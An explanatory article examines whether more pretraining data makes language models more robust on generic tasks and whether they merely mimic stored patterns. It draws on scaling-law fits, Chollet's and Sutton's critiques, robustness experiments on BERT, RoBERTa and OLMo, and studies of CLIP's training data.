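# More pretraining data, robustness, and whether language models only mimic patterns

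## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers have improved them in large part by training them on more text. A common explanation of why this works is that text is full of patterns, which a model stores and reuses. On this view, training on more text makes a model more dependable because fewer ordinary requests fall outside the patterns it has stored, and reusing those patterns is most of what a language model can do.

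Researchers who accept the start of that explanation disagree sharply about its end. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people on different sides use words like "pattern", "memorise" and "robust" to mean different things.

### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to autocomplete. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Nobody labels the text or marks which skill a given sentence exercises.

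Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent, on a geometric average. No predictor can reach zero loss on real text. Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before naming his favourite colour, which a stranger can only guess.

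A test is in-distribution if its material is the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it isn't. For a model trained on newspapers, next week's paper is in-distribution and a page of hospital notes is out-of-distribution. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when the input differs from its training data or its first tests. Generic tasks are everyday tasks the model wasn't specially trained for, such as answering questions, summarising a document or writing routine code.

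### What ten times more data does to the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. The best known comes from a DeepMind team: Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses to

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

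Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because writers are not fully predictable. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Those constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D runs to hundreds of billions, and the fitting program had averaged its errors instead of summing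 them, which made it stop too early. One of the original lead authors confirmed the second mistake. The correction also resolved an inconsistency. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger network has to be trained on less text. The original constants put the best balance at about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own main model, Chinchilla, at 20. The corrected constants also give about 20.

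Now take a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. On the corrected constants its loss is

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Ten times more text divides the last term by 10^0.3658, or about 2.32, and leaves the others alone:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0324 = 1.9311

The loss falls by 0.043, a little over 2 per cent, and the probability of the typical correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.5 per cent. (With the original constants, the loss falls by 0.078, nearly twice as much.) A further tenfold increase in text would lower the loss by only another 0.018, and no amount of text would bring the loss of a network this size below 1.899.

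These figures are rough. The standard error on B is more than half of B, and the constants depend on the text. On C4, a collection of web pages, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a value of about 0.35 for both exponents, which it required to be equal. The runs behind the formula also used at most about 500 billion tokens, far fewer than 14 trillion, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the losses of larger runs poorly from those of smaller ones. The general shape of the curve, in which more data helps but by less each time, is more reliable than the exact values.

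Developers train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that a company that will run a model millions of times may prefer a small network trained on far more data, because it is cheaper to use.

### Why a lower loss should help with ordinary tasks

Wei argues that predicting the next word over a large body of text amounts to practising many tasks at once, which is why a two per cent gain in next-token prediction could be a reason to expect better summaries. Preferring "Copenhagen" to "London" after "The capital of Denmark is" requires a fact about the world. Preferring "good" to "bad" at the end of an enthusiastic film review requires some grasp of sentiment, and completing a sum on a page of school arithmetic requires addition, or at least something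 that stands in for it. Most of the tasks are odder, such as predicting where a comma will go. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) describes prompting as phrasing a request so that a good answer is the likely continuation, which is how a user draws on this practice.

Wei treats the overall loss as a weighted average over all these tasks, so it can fall without improvement on every task. If a model's grammar is already perfect, for example, the next gain comes entirely from other tasks. Wei's September 2024 slides, *Intuitions on language models*, sort 202 tasks from the BIG-Bench test collection by how accuracy changes with scale. Accuracy rose smoothly on 29 per cent of them, and on 33 per cent it stayed near chance and then rose abruptly. It was flat on 22 per cent, showed no relation to scale on 13 per cent and got worse on 2.5 per cent. "Scale"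 here combines larger networks with more text, so these figures do not isolate the effect of data.

A better comparison for that purpose is Chinchilla against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Both used the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The training method also changed in some smaller ways, so the extra text may not account for all of the gain. An average exam score also doesn't show how well accuracy holds up when the wording or subject changes.

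The loss also doesn't match what users want, because it rewards a model for predicting what a writer wrote, mistakes included. The blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) adds in *larger language models may disappoint you* that larger models get better both at doing a task and at working out from the prompt which task the user has in mind. Both improvements are equally welcome to users, but test scores combine them, so anyone who reads the scores as a measure of ability will overestimate how much ability has grown.

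### The argument in three claims

The common explanation makes three separate claims:

1. More pretraining data makes language models more robust on generic tasks.
2. Mimicry of patterns stored from the training text is how it does so.
3. This mimicry is the core of what language models can do.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support another, though people often present it that way. Researchers can measure a model's robustness without knowing how it produces its answers, so a good result on claim 1 doesn't settle claim 2. Claim 2 could also be true and claim 3 false, if stored patterns account for most everyday answers but the same model does something else on harder problems.

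The fullest statement of the claim comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet describes a language model as an "interpolative memory", a very large curve fitted to data that can fill in between the points it has stored. In his account, the model stores facts and also small programs, which are procedures for answering particular kinds of question. Given a problem, it fetches the program that fits and runs it. Patel objected that even a school exercise takes reasoning, such as finding how many students in a class of 30 are not eleven, twelve or thirteen when a tenth are eleven, a fifth are twelve and a third are thirteen. Chollet accepted the word "reasoning" here if it meant finding the right template and putting new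 values into it. In a stronger sense, he said, reasoning means building a new program on the spot for a problem that no stored program fits, and he held that language models are very poor at this.

Chollet accepts the first two claims. He told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling would keep bringing gains, and he agrees that more data and larger networks make a model useful for more things. In his view, scaling adds skill. He defines intelligence as the ability to master an unfamiliar problem quickly from little data, and he holds that a larger bank of templates does not increase it "one bit", because the space of possible tasks is endless and the world keeps changing.

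But Chollet's version of claim 1 is narrower than it first appears. More data can make a model more dependable by reducing how many inputs are unfamiliar to it, or by helping it cope better with unfamiliar ones. Chollet accepts the first effect but comes close to flatly denying the second. He compares language models with self-driving cars that work in the San Francisco area and would fail in London. Patel replied that with so much training text, it becomes hard to say what is unfamiliar at all. He suggested that the distinction may not matter much in practice if nearly everything people ask for lies inside the training distribution. Chollet accepted that memorisation could automate almost anything in a static world. Asked whether most jobs are static, he allowed that many things could be automated, but added that intelligence becomes necessary once a job involves change, novelty or uncertainty.

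Patel cited Google's report that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary in the prompt. Chollet answered that the model had presumably found the required template somewhere in its training data. He may have been right, but his account cannot be proved wrong if any success can count as retrieving a template that nobody has seen. He did name evidence that would change his mind, a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts to tasks truly new to it. He had also built a set of puzzles, ARC, on which he expected models to keep struggling.

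### Two other conclusions

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), says in Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models mimic people. He distinguishes predicting what a person would say, which they can do, from predicting what will happen. He also says that they have no goal in the world and that nothing in their training marks one reply as right and another as wrong, so there is no ground truth against which to correct what they have learned. He accepts that they improve as more human knowledge goes into them, but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

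This complaint differs from Chollet's, although both men talk about imitation. Chollet criticizes how a model produces its answers, while Sutton criticizes what it is trained to do, so his complaint would stand however sophisticated the model's methods were. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. His distinction between what people say and what happens is less clear for text than he suggests, since a great deal of writing reports what happened next. His stronger point is that a model in use does not change when something unexpected happens.

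Optimists about scaling start from nearly the same premise, that pretraining teaches a model the regularities of text, but draw the opposite conclusion. In nost's reconstruction, they argue that the loss will keep falling with more computing power and data. It may well reach the intrinsic entropy of text, the E of the formula, at which point the model has captured every pattern, however hard. Text includes textbooks on advanced mathematics and debates between leading economists. A model that could not produce such things would have a higher loss, so a model that had captured every pattern would have a large share of human abilities. Finally, they argue that this will happen quickly enough to matter.

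If that is right, "it only learns patterns" does not describe a limitation, because the results of reasoning are among the patterns. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the essayist Gwern wrote in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, is the best-known defence of this view. Spelling and common words account for most of the early fall in loss, and what remains late in training is rare and subtle. Gwern estimates that picking "he" or "she" at random, instead of always getting the pronoun right, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss, and that wrongly treating a living character as dead later in a story adds far less. At about four characters to a token, the gain from the tenfold increase in data worked out above is roughly 0.015 bits per character. A gain that looks negligible on a chart could therefore include a good deal of competence, but the formula doesn't show whether it does.

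The formula also doesn't show how much is left to learn. E, the loss floor, is a fitted constant, and two fits to largely the same experiments put it at 1.69 and 1.82. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor with the original constants and about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones.

nost accepts the whole argument except the speed. It might take one more tenfold increase to make a model noticeably smarter, or a hundred of them, and the abilities people care about might sit in the last sliver of loss before the floor. On nost's own view scale mostly "de-noises" what small models can already do: strengths become more robust and easier to call on, and no fundamentally new ones appear. That is claim 1 almost word for word, from someone who doubted that much else would follow. The draft dates from July 2021, and by the time of publication that November its author no longer stood by all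 of it. The optimism has lasted. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) has the head of Anthropic expecting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, though by then the scaling under discussion included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

### Copying, template filling and rule learning

Much of this turns on what it means to mimic a pattern, and there are at least three readings.

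On the copying reading, a model reproduces stretches of its training text. It answers the exercise about the class of 30 because that exercise and its answer were in the data. On the template-filling reading, it has a stored scheme for exercises of this type (work out each fraction of the total, add them up, subtract) and fills in the new values. Most of Chollet's remarks fit this reading. His example is the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that models of 2024 could manage shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine because they had stored particular cases and lacked the general method. On the rule-learning reading, a model trained on many examples learns a procedure that works for cases unlike any of them, so a shift of nine is no harder than a shift of three.

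The readings predict different things, and this makes the dispute open to experiment.

| Reading | A task that is rare in the training text | A familiar problem, altered | A new problem that no stored scheme fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fails unless the text has that very item, preferably many times | Gives the answer to the original | Fails |
| Template filling | Weaker than on common tasks, since there were fewer examples from which to store a scheme | Survives new names and numbers; fails when the change calls for a different method | Fails, often by applying the nearest scheme |
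| Rule learning | As good as on common tasks wherever the same rule covers both | Right as long as the rule covers the change | Can succeed where known rules combine into a solution |

Real models may well do all of these, copying a famous speech, filling in a template for a cover letter and applying a rule to a sum, so a finding about one kind of task does not show how a model handles the others. The predictions are also less clear-cut than a table suggests. A model that has a rule may still make mistakes on rare inputs, for instance because it misreads them, and a model with enough fine-grained templates can appear to have a rule until someone finds a case the templates don't cover.

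A critic could refute the mimicry claim if it means copying or template filling, but if it means rule learning, it comes very close to the views it is meant to oppose. Gwern argues that a model learns to do arithmetic because the training text holds far too many sums to memorise. A table of stored answers is the easier solution at first, but it grows without limit as examples are added, and eventually the simplest model that predicts them all "just is arithmetic". Chollet made a similar argument to Patel. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it has to compress what it learns, which pushes it towards short, reusable programs that generalise better. Patel raised the case of grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much longer training, begins to get unseen ones right. Chollet described this as memorisation plus regularisation (a pressure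 towards simpler solutions) and agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization".

The two sides can agree on how a network learned to add and still disagree about whether the result counts as mimicry. Chollet holds that anyone who has learned to add, including a schoolchild, has memorised a program. He still denies that language models can build a new program when no stored one fits, but he described even this as a matter of degree, since new programs are made from pieces of old ones and people also always mix recall with reasoning. A defender of the mimicry claim who falls back on this reading can accommodate nearly any success a model has, but must give up predicting most of the failures that "mere mimicry" seemed to imply.

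## Does pretraining on more data make a language model more robust?

Training on more text usually raises a language model's scores on both the original test and a new one. The higher score on the new test doesn't by itself show that the model is more robust, because a model that is better at a task tends to be better at unfamiliar versions of it too. To separate robustness from general improvement, researchers compare the model's score on the new, out-of-distribution test with the score predicted from its in-distribution performance.

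### Effective robustness

Suppose researchers train many models to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then test each of them on more film reviews and on reviews of kitchen appliances. They plot one score against the other and fit a trend line, f, which gives the appliance score that usually goes with a given film score. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

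effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − f(in-distribution accuracy)

Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 90 per cent on film reviews will score 70 per cent on appliance reviews. A model that scores 90 per cent on films and 76 per cent on appliances then has 6 points of effective robustness. A second model scores 95 per cent on films and 78 per cent on appliances, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. It is still the better choice for sorting appliance reviews, because it scores two points higher on them, but that advantage comes entirely from being better at judging reviews in general.

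If more data improves a model at all, it will almost certainly reduce the model's mistakes on unfamiliar input. The stronger version of claim 1, that more data also raises effective robustness, is closer to what Chollet doubts.

### Controlled experiments on small models

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the stronger version directly in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They used versions of RoBERTa, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The versions were pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text and were otherwise alike. The researchers then fine-tuned each version, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. They did this with samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results, so that they could compare versions at the same in-distribution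 accuracy.

The experiments covered 14 datasets and three tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), sentiment analysis, and extractive question answering, in which a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. More pretraining text consistently cut the number of labelled examples a model needed to reach a given accuracy. It also raised average effective robustness in inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering.

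The averages did not reliably predict results on individual tests. In question answering, more pretraining did not change average robustness, but it did make models more robust on one set of biomedical questions. Liu and colleagues found similar exceptions when they varied the size of the network instead of the amount of text. In sentiment analysis, larger networks were more robust on average. But they were less robust when fine-tuned on single-sentence film reviews and tested on reviews a paragraph or more long, because they improved on the short reviews and did no better on the long ones.

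A billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on, and people now mostly prompt a general model instead of fine-tuning a small one for each task, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the size of the effect in current models. It is still useful because only the amount of text changed, and even then the benefit depended on the task.

An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), helps to explain the unevenness. It examines what happens when training examples contain a misleading cue. There is such a cue in MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails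 on a pair such as "The lawyer who paid the judge left" and "The judge left". The HANS test set consists of pairs with this kind of overlap. The shortcut fails on half of them, so a model that relies on it scores about 50 per cent.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
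| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | About 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times more text. RoBERTa-base scores 2.9 points higher than BERT-base on MNLI, the familiar test, and 11.6 points higher on HANS, the unfamiliar one. This may not be a gain in robustness in the strict sense, because enlarging BERT without adding text also adds 1.7 points on MNLI and 8.9 on HANS. In both cases, the HANS score rises by four or five points for each point gained on MNLI. Five models are too few for a trend line, but RoBERTa-base may simply be further along the same line as BERT.

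Tu and colleagues wanted to know how the pretrained models had escaped the shortcut. The variety of the pretraining text might have taught them to handle sentences unlike any in MNLI, or they might have learned from the few MNLI examples that contradict the shortcut. In 727 of MNLI's pairs, fewer than 2 in 1,000, the second sentence uses only words from the first and still doesn't follow from it. The researchers deleted such counterexamples from the fine-tuning data, starting with those that had the greatest overlap. When the deletions reached 6.4 per cent, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of examples at random didn't cause this drop. RoBERTa-large, which had both the most parameters and the most pretraining text, held up slightly better than the rest.

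So pretraining had enabled the models to learn from a few hundred exceptions that a network without pretraining would have ignored, but the models still needed those exceptions. The benefit also depended on how hard the exceptions were to learn from. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the fine-tuning data included 247 pairs of sentences that had the same words in a different order and different meanings. Pretraining hardly helped on this task. On a test of such pairs, BERT-base scored 36.1 per cent and RoBERTa-base 42.6, against 40.6 for a network with no pretraining. These sentences were longer and grammatically more complicated than those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100 per cent accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90 on the paraphrase test, even with nearly 12,000 examples.

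This fits the weaker version of claim 1 better than the stronger one. These models handled an unusual input when their fine-tuning data contained similar examples, and pretraining reduced the number of such examples they needed.

### Rewording, formatting and token boundaries

Studies of larger models mostly change the input and measure how far accuracy falls. This is easier than estimating effective robustness, but the drops in accuracy are harder to interpret.

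Rewording a question is among the mildest changes. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five rewordings each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests, and gave them to 34 models. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the reworded questions than on the originals, five did about as well and one did better. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the wordings for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the test. The models' ranking stayed almost the same.

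Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79, but among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. The negative correlation is probably due to six small models that each scored almost the same on every test, between 22 and 27 per cent, as a model would if it chose the same option every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent but useless, so a small fall in accuracy is evidence of robustness only if the model was accurate to begin with.

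Many models may also have been trained on the original questions, because these date from 2017 to 2020. This problem is known as contamination. If a model has partly memorised a question, rewording it removes that advantage, and the fall in accuracy shows that the original score was too high. More training text could then make the fall larger by adding more copies of the test. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on the older tests, but the trend was not statistically significant.

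The losses from rewording vary a good deal between models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy on original questions, 56.4 on paraphrases and 54.5 on versions that referred to things indirectly. GPT-4o lost nothing on the indirect versions, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, which had the highest accuracy on the originals (83.3 per cent), each lost 14.6 points. Some of that loss may be because an indirect question takes an extra step to answer. However, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that simple paraphrasing also lowered the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, by between 6 and 10 points on school science questions. *RoParQ* (2025), a collection of reworded questions from several tests, shows that robustness to rewording typically rises with the number of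 parameters, but even the larger models are not fully consistent.

The wording and layout of the whole prompt can also greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including studies that changed only separators, capital letters or spacing. One study it cites found that the score of Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, differed by 45 points between its best and worst prompts and fell as low as 9.38 per cent. In another, which tested 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' rankings. Lunardi's team found stable rankings when they reworded the questions but kept the instruction the same.

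A model's input can also change while the text stays the same. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given string the same way, although its vocabulary allows many others. For example, it might represent "time" as one token when it could use "ti" and "me". Since a model was trained almost entirely on the standard divisions, others are out-of-distribution even though a reader would see no difference. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random divisions on three models in 27 languages and six tasks. Average performance fell by 23.8 per cent of its original value for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. When they split the text into single characters, the losses were 41, 16 and 21 per cent respectively.

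Ghosh and Jyothi also compared three sizes of Qwen3 on two tasks with short answers. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the loss shrank from 21.1 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 19.9 with 8 billion and 16.2 with 14 billion. Accuracy on normally divided text was nearly the same for all three, between 44 and 46 per cent. This is close to a test of effective robustness, which compares scores on unfamiliar input between models that score equally on familiar input, and it favours the larger models. But it varies model size, not data. The loss was generally smaller in languages with a lot of training text, especially English, which would fit an effect of data. However, Ghosh and Jyothi point out that they can't separate this from other differences between languages, such as each one's share of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

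Some evidence suggests that this kind of robustness comes from later training rather than pretraining. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compared versions of the same open models from successive stages of development. Models that had only been pretrained couldn't write coherent text after an unusually divided prompt, though their output sometimes showed that they had picked up its topic. Models became able to respond normally with fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, which uses far less text than pretraining. Comparing only finished models can therefore make robustness produced by a later stage look like an effect of pretraining data.

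### One model at successive points in its training

Researchers can study the effect of the amount of data more cleanly by following one model through pretraining. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals, so researchers can compare the same model after 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did this with the OLMo3 and Apertus models. They designed tests in which a simple pattern suggests one answer but the task requires another. In one, the prompt lists sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum has an answer that doesn't fit the sequence, and the model can either work it out or continue the sequence. Other tests asked for the opposite of the usual label on a film review, or used claims that sound false but are true.

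Resistance to such patterns swung back and forth during training instead of growing as one would expect. On the sums, OLMo3-32B was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary tests stayed steady throughout pretraining. Wen and colleagues saw the same swings in the probabilities that the model gave to right and wrong answers, which suggests that the swings were not a product of the way the test is scored. A single unlucky update did not explain them either, since one further training step made almost no difference and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers' explanation is that simple and general methods compete for a limited number of parameters, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which method prevails.

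Their tests don't show that a model in ordinary use would lose all its ability to do arithmetic between one checkpoint and the next, because the examples are deliberately misleading in a way that everyday prompts seldom are. It is also somewhat reasonable for a network that predicts text to continue a pattern that has held through 32 examples, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the person asking wanted. But the result does undermine the inference that a model whose loss falls smoothly is steadily becoming more robust. Overall, Wen and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more training tokens followed the misleading patterns less often. More data helped, but a later checkpoint was not always more robust than an earlier one.

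The swings can carry over into the finished model. After the same further training in mathematics, a checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one taken after 4.9 trillion scored 29.8 per cent. The researchers chose this pair because the two differed so much on their tests, so the gap is larger than is typical. Resistance to deliberate attack is a separate property, and more data doesn't reliably improve it. In the same pair, the later checkpoint was less resistant.

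### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Most people use a model only after its developers have fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after this step. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on dialogues with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task (the learning rate controls the size of each update).

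Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. It performed only as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The decline, which Springer and colleagues call "catastrophic overtraining", began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

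Robustness here means tolerance of changes to a model's parameters, which fine-tuning alters, whereas every other experiment in this section changed the model's input. To study sensitivity to parameter changes on its own, the researchers trained networks of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to networks that had trained longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Up to a point, more pretraining improved a network by more than it increased this damage, so the network still performed better after the noise or fine-tuning. Beyond that point, more pretraining made it perform worse after these changes.

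They also derived this reversal mathematically for a very simple network, two linear layers of width d, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise something new to disturb. If each parameter receives noise of variance γ², the added loss is 2dγ²σ. The change in loss from learning one more feature is therefore about

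(2dγ² − σ) σ

which is negative, and so an improvement, only while σ is greater than 2dγ². Features learned later are weaker, so eventually each one costs more under noise than it contributes. A language model is far more complicated than this, but the derivation shows that the effect needs no flaw in the data.

In a later paper, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same growing sensitivity in networks of 20 to 150 million parameters trained in the standard way. The paper shares authors with the earlier one, so this isn't an independent replication. They trace the problem to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. They tested a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. When fine-tuned on computer code, one network trained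 this way lost 80 per cent less of its earlier ability than with standard training, for the same progress on the code. They also used the method for a short final stage of training on a billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on mathematics, that model forgot 31 per cent less than with the standard recipe.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) independently found that later checkpoints of several other open models also forget more when fine-tuned at high learning rates. They dispute the cause, however, and attribute the increase mainly to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall, and forgetting jumped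 at the same point. If they are right, the number of tokens is not the main cause, and a different schedule or gentler fine-tuning would avoid much of the forgetting. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

The original paper's experiments on small networks are some evidence that the learning rate schedule doesn't explain everything. Springer's team had noticed that the OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens, so they lowered the rate to zero in all their own runs. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of more tokens.

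Nobody has established how much this affects the models people use. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to get worse at roughly 2,500. Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, has nearly 1,900. Small commercial models may already be close to the limit if it depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio is a poor guide if the learning rate matters more.

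## Is it the amount of data or its variety that helps?

When developers give a model more text, that text is usually more varied too. BERT's text came from books and Wikipedia, while RoBERTa's also included news articles and web pages, so either the amount or the variety could explain RoBERTa's better scores. If amount alone makes models robust, developers can collect more of the kind of text they already have, but if variety does, the content of the extra text matters more than its length.

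### What made CLIP robust

Researchers first cleanly separated the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety in CLIP, an image-classifying model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. It turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network until a picture's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a new picture, a user compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest match.

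The standard test for such models is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have built several versions of it with unfamiliar images. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, and most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, although people do equally well on both. CLIP lost only 6 points, and it also had high effective robustness on sketches, on paintings and sculptures, and on objects photographed from odd angles.

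CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in too many ways for the cause of its robustness to be obvious. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.2 million, took them from the web at large, and used captions instead of category labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined these differences separately.

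They first tested the effect of the captions. For 463,622 ImageNet pictures, they recovered the text that the photographers had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They then trained one model on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both models fell on roughly the same trend line, so the captions had not added robustness.

Next they took 14.8 million Flickr pictures from YFCC, a collection that does make CLIP models more robust, and trained a network on the pictures alone. To teach it the ImageNet categories, they used only the 11 per cent of pictures whose captions contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 on the unfamiliar versions. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with all their captions scored 37.9 and 19.9, and the two had similar effective robustness. Changing the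 pictures had therefore made much more difference than removing most of the language.

To judge the effect of the amount of data, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by two other teams, who had trained models on random parts of a dataset. Each part had the same mix of pictures as the whole. Models trained on smaller parts were less accurate but had the same effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust because its training data was more diverse. Their experiments show that the source of the pictures matters, but the experiments did not vary diversity on its own, and a year later *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. If diversity is the cause, combining several sources should help. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this with six collections of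 pictures and captions, including YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock.

No collection was best on everything. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects seen from odd angles. When the researchers trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of web pictures, its trend line fell between those of models trained on either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs from both sources gave nearly the same line. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave the same line as training one model on the mixture, so the mixed model did not combine the strengths of its sources.

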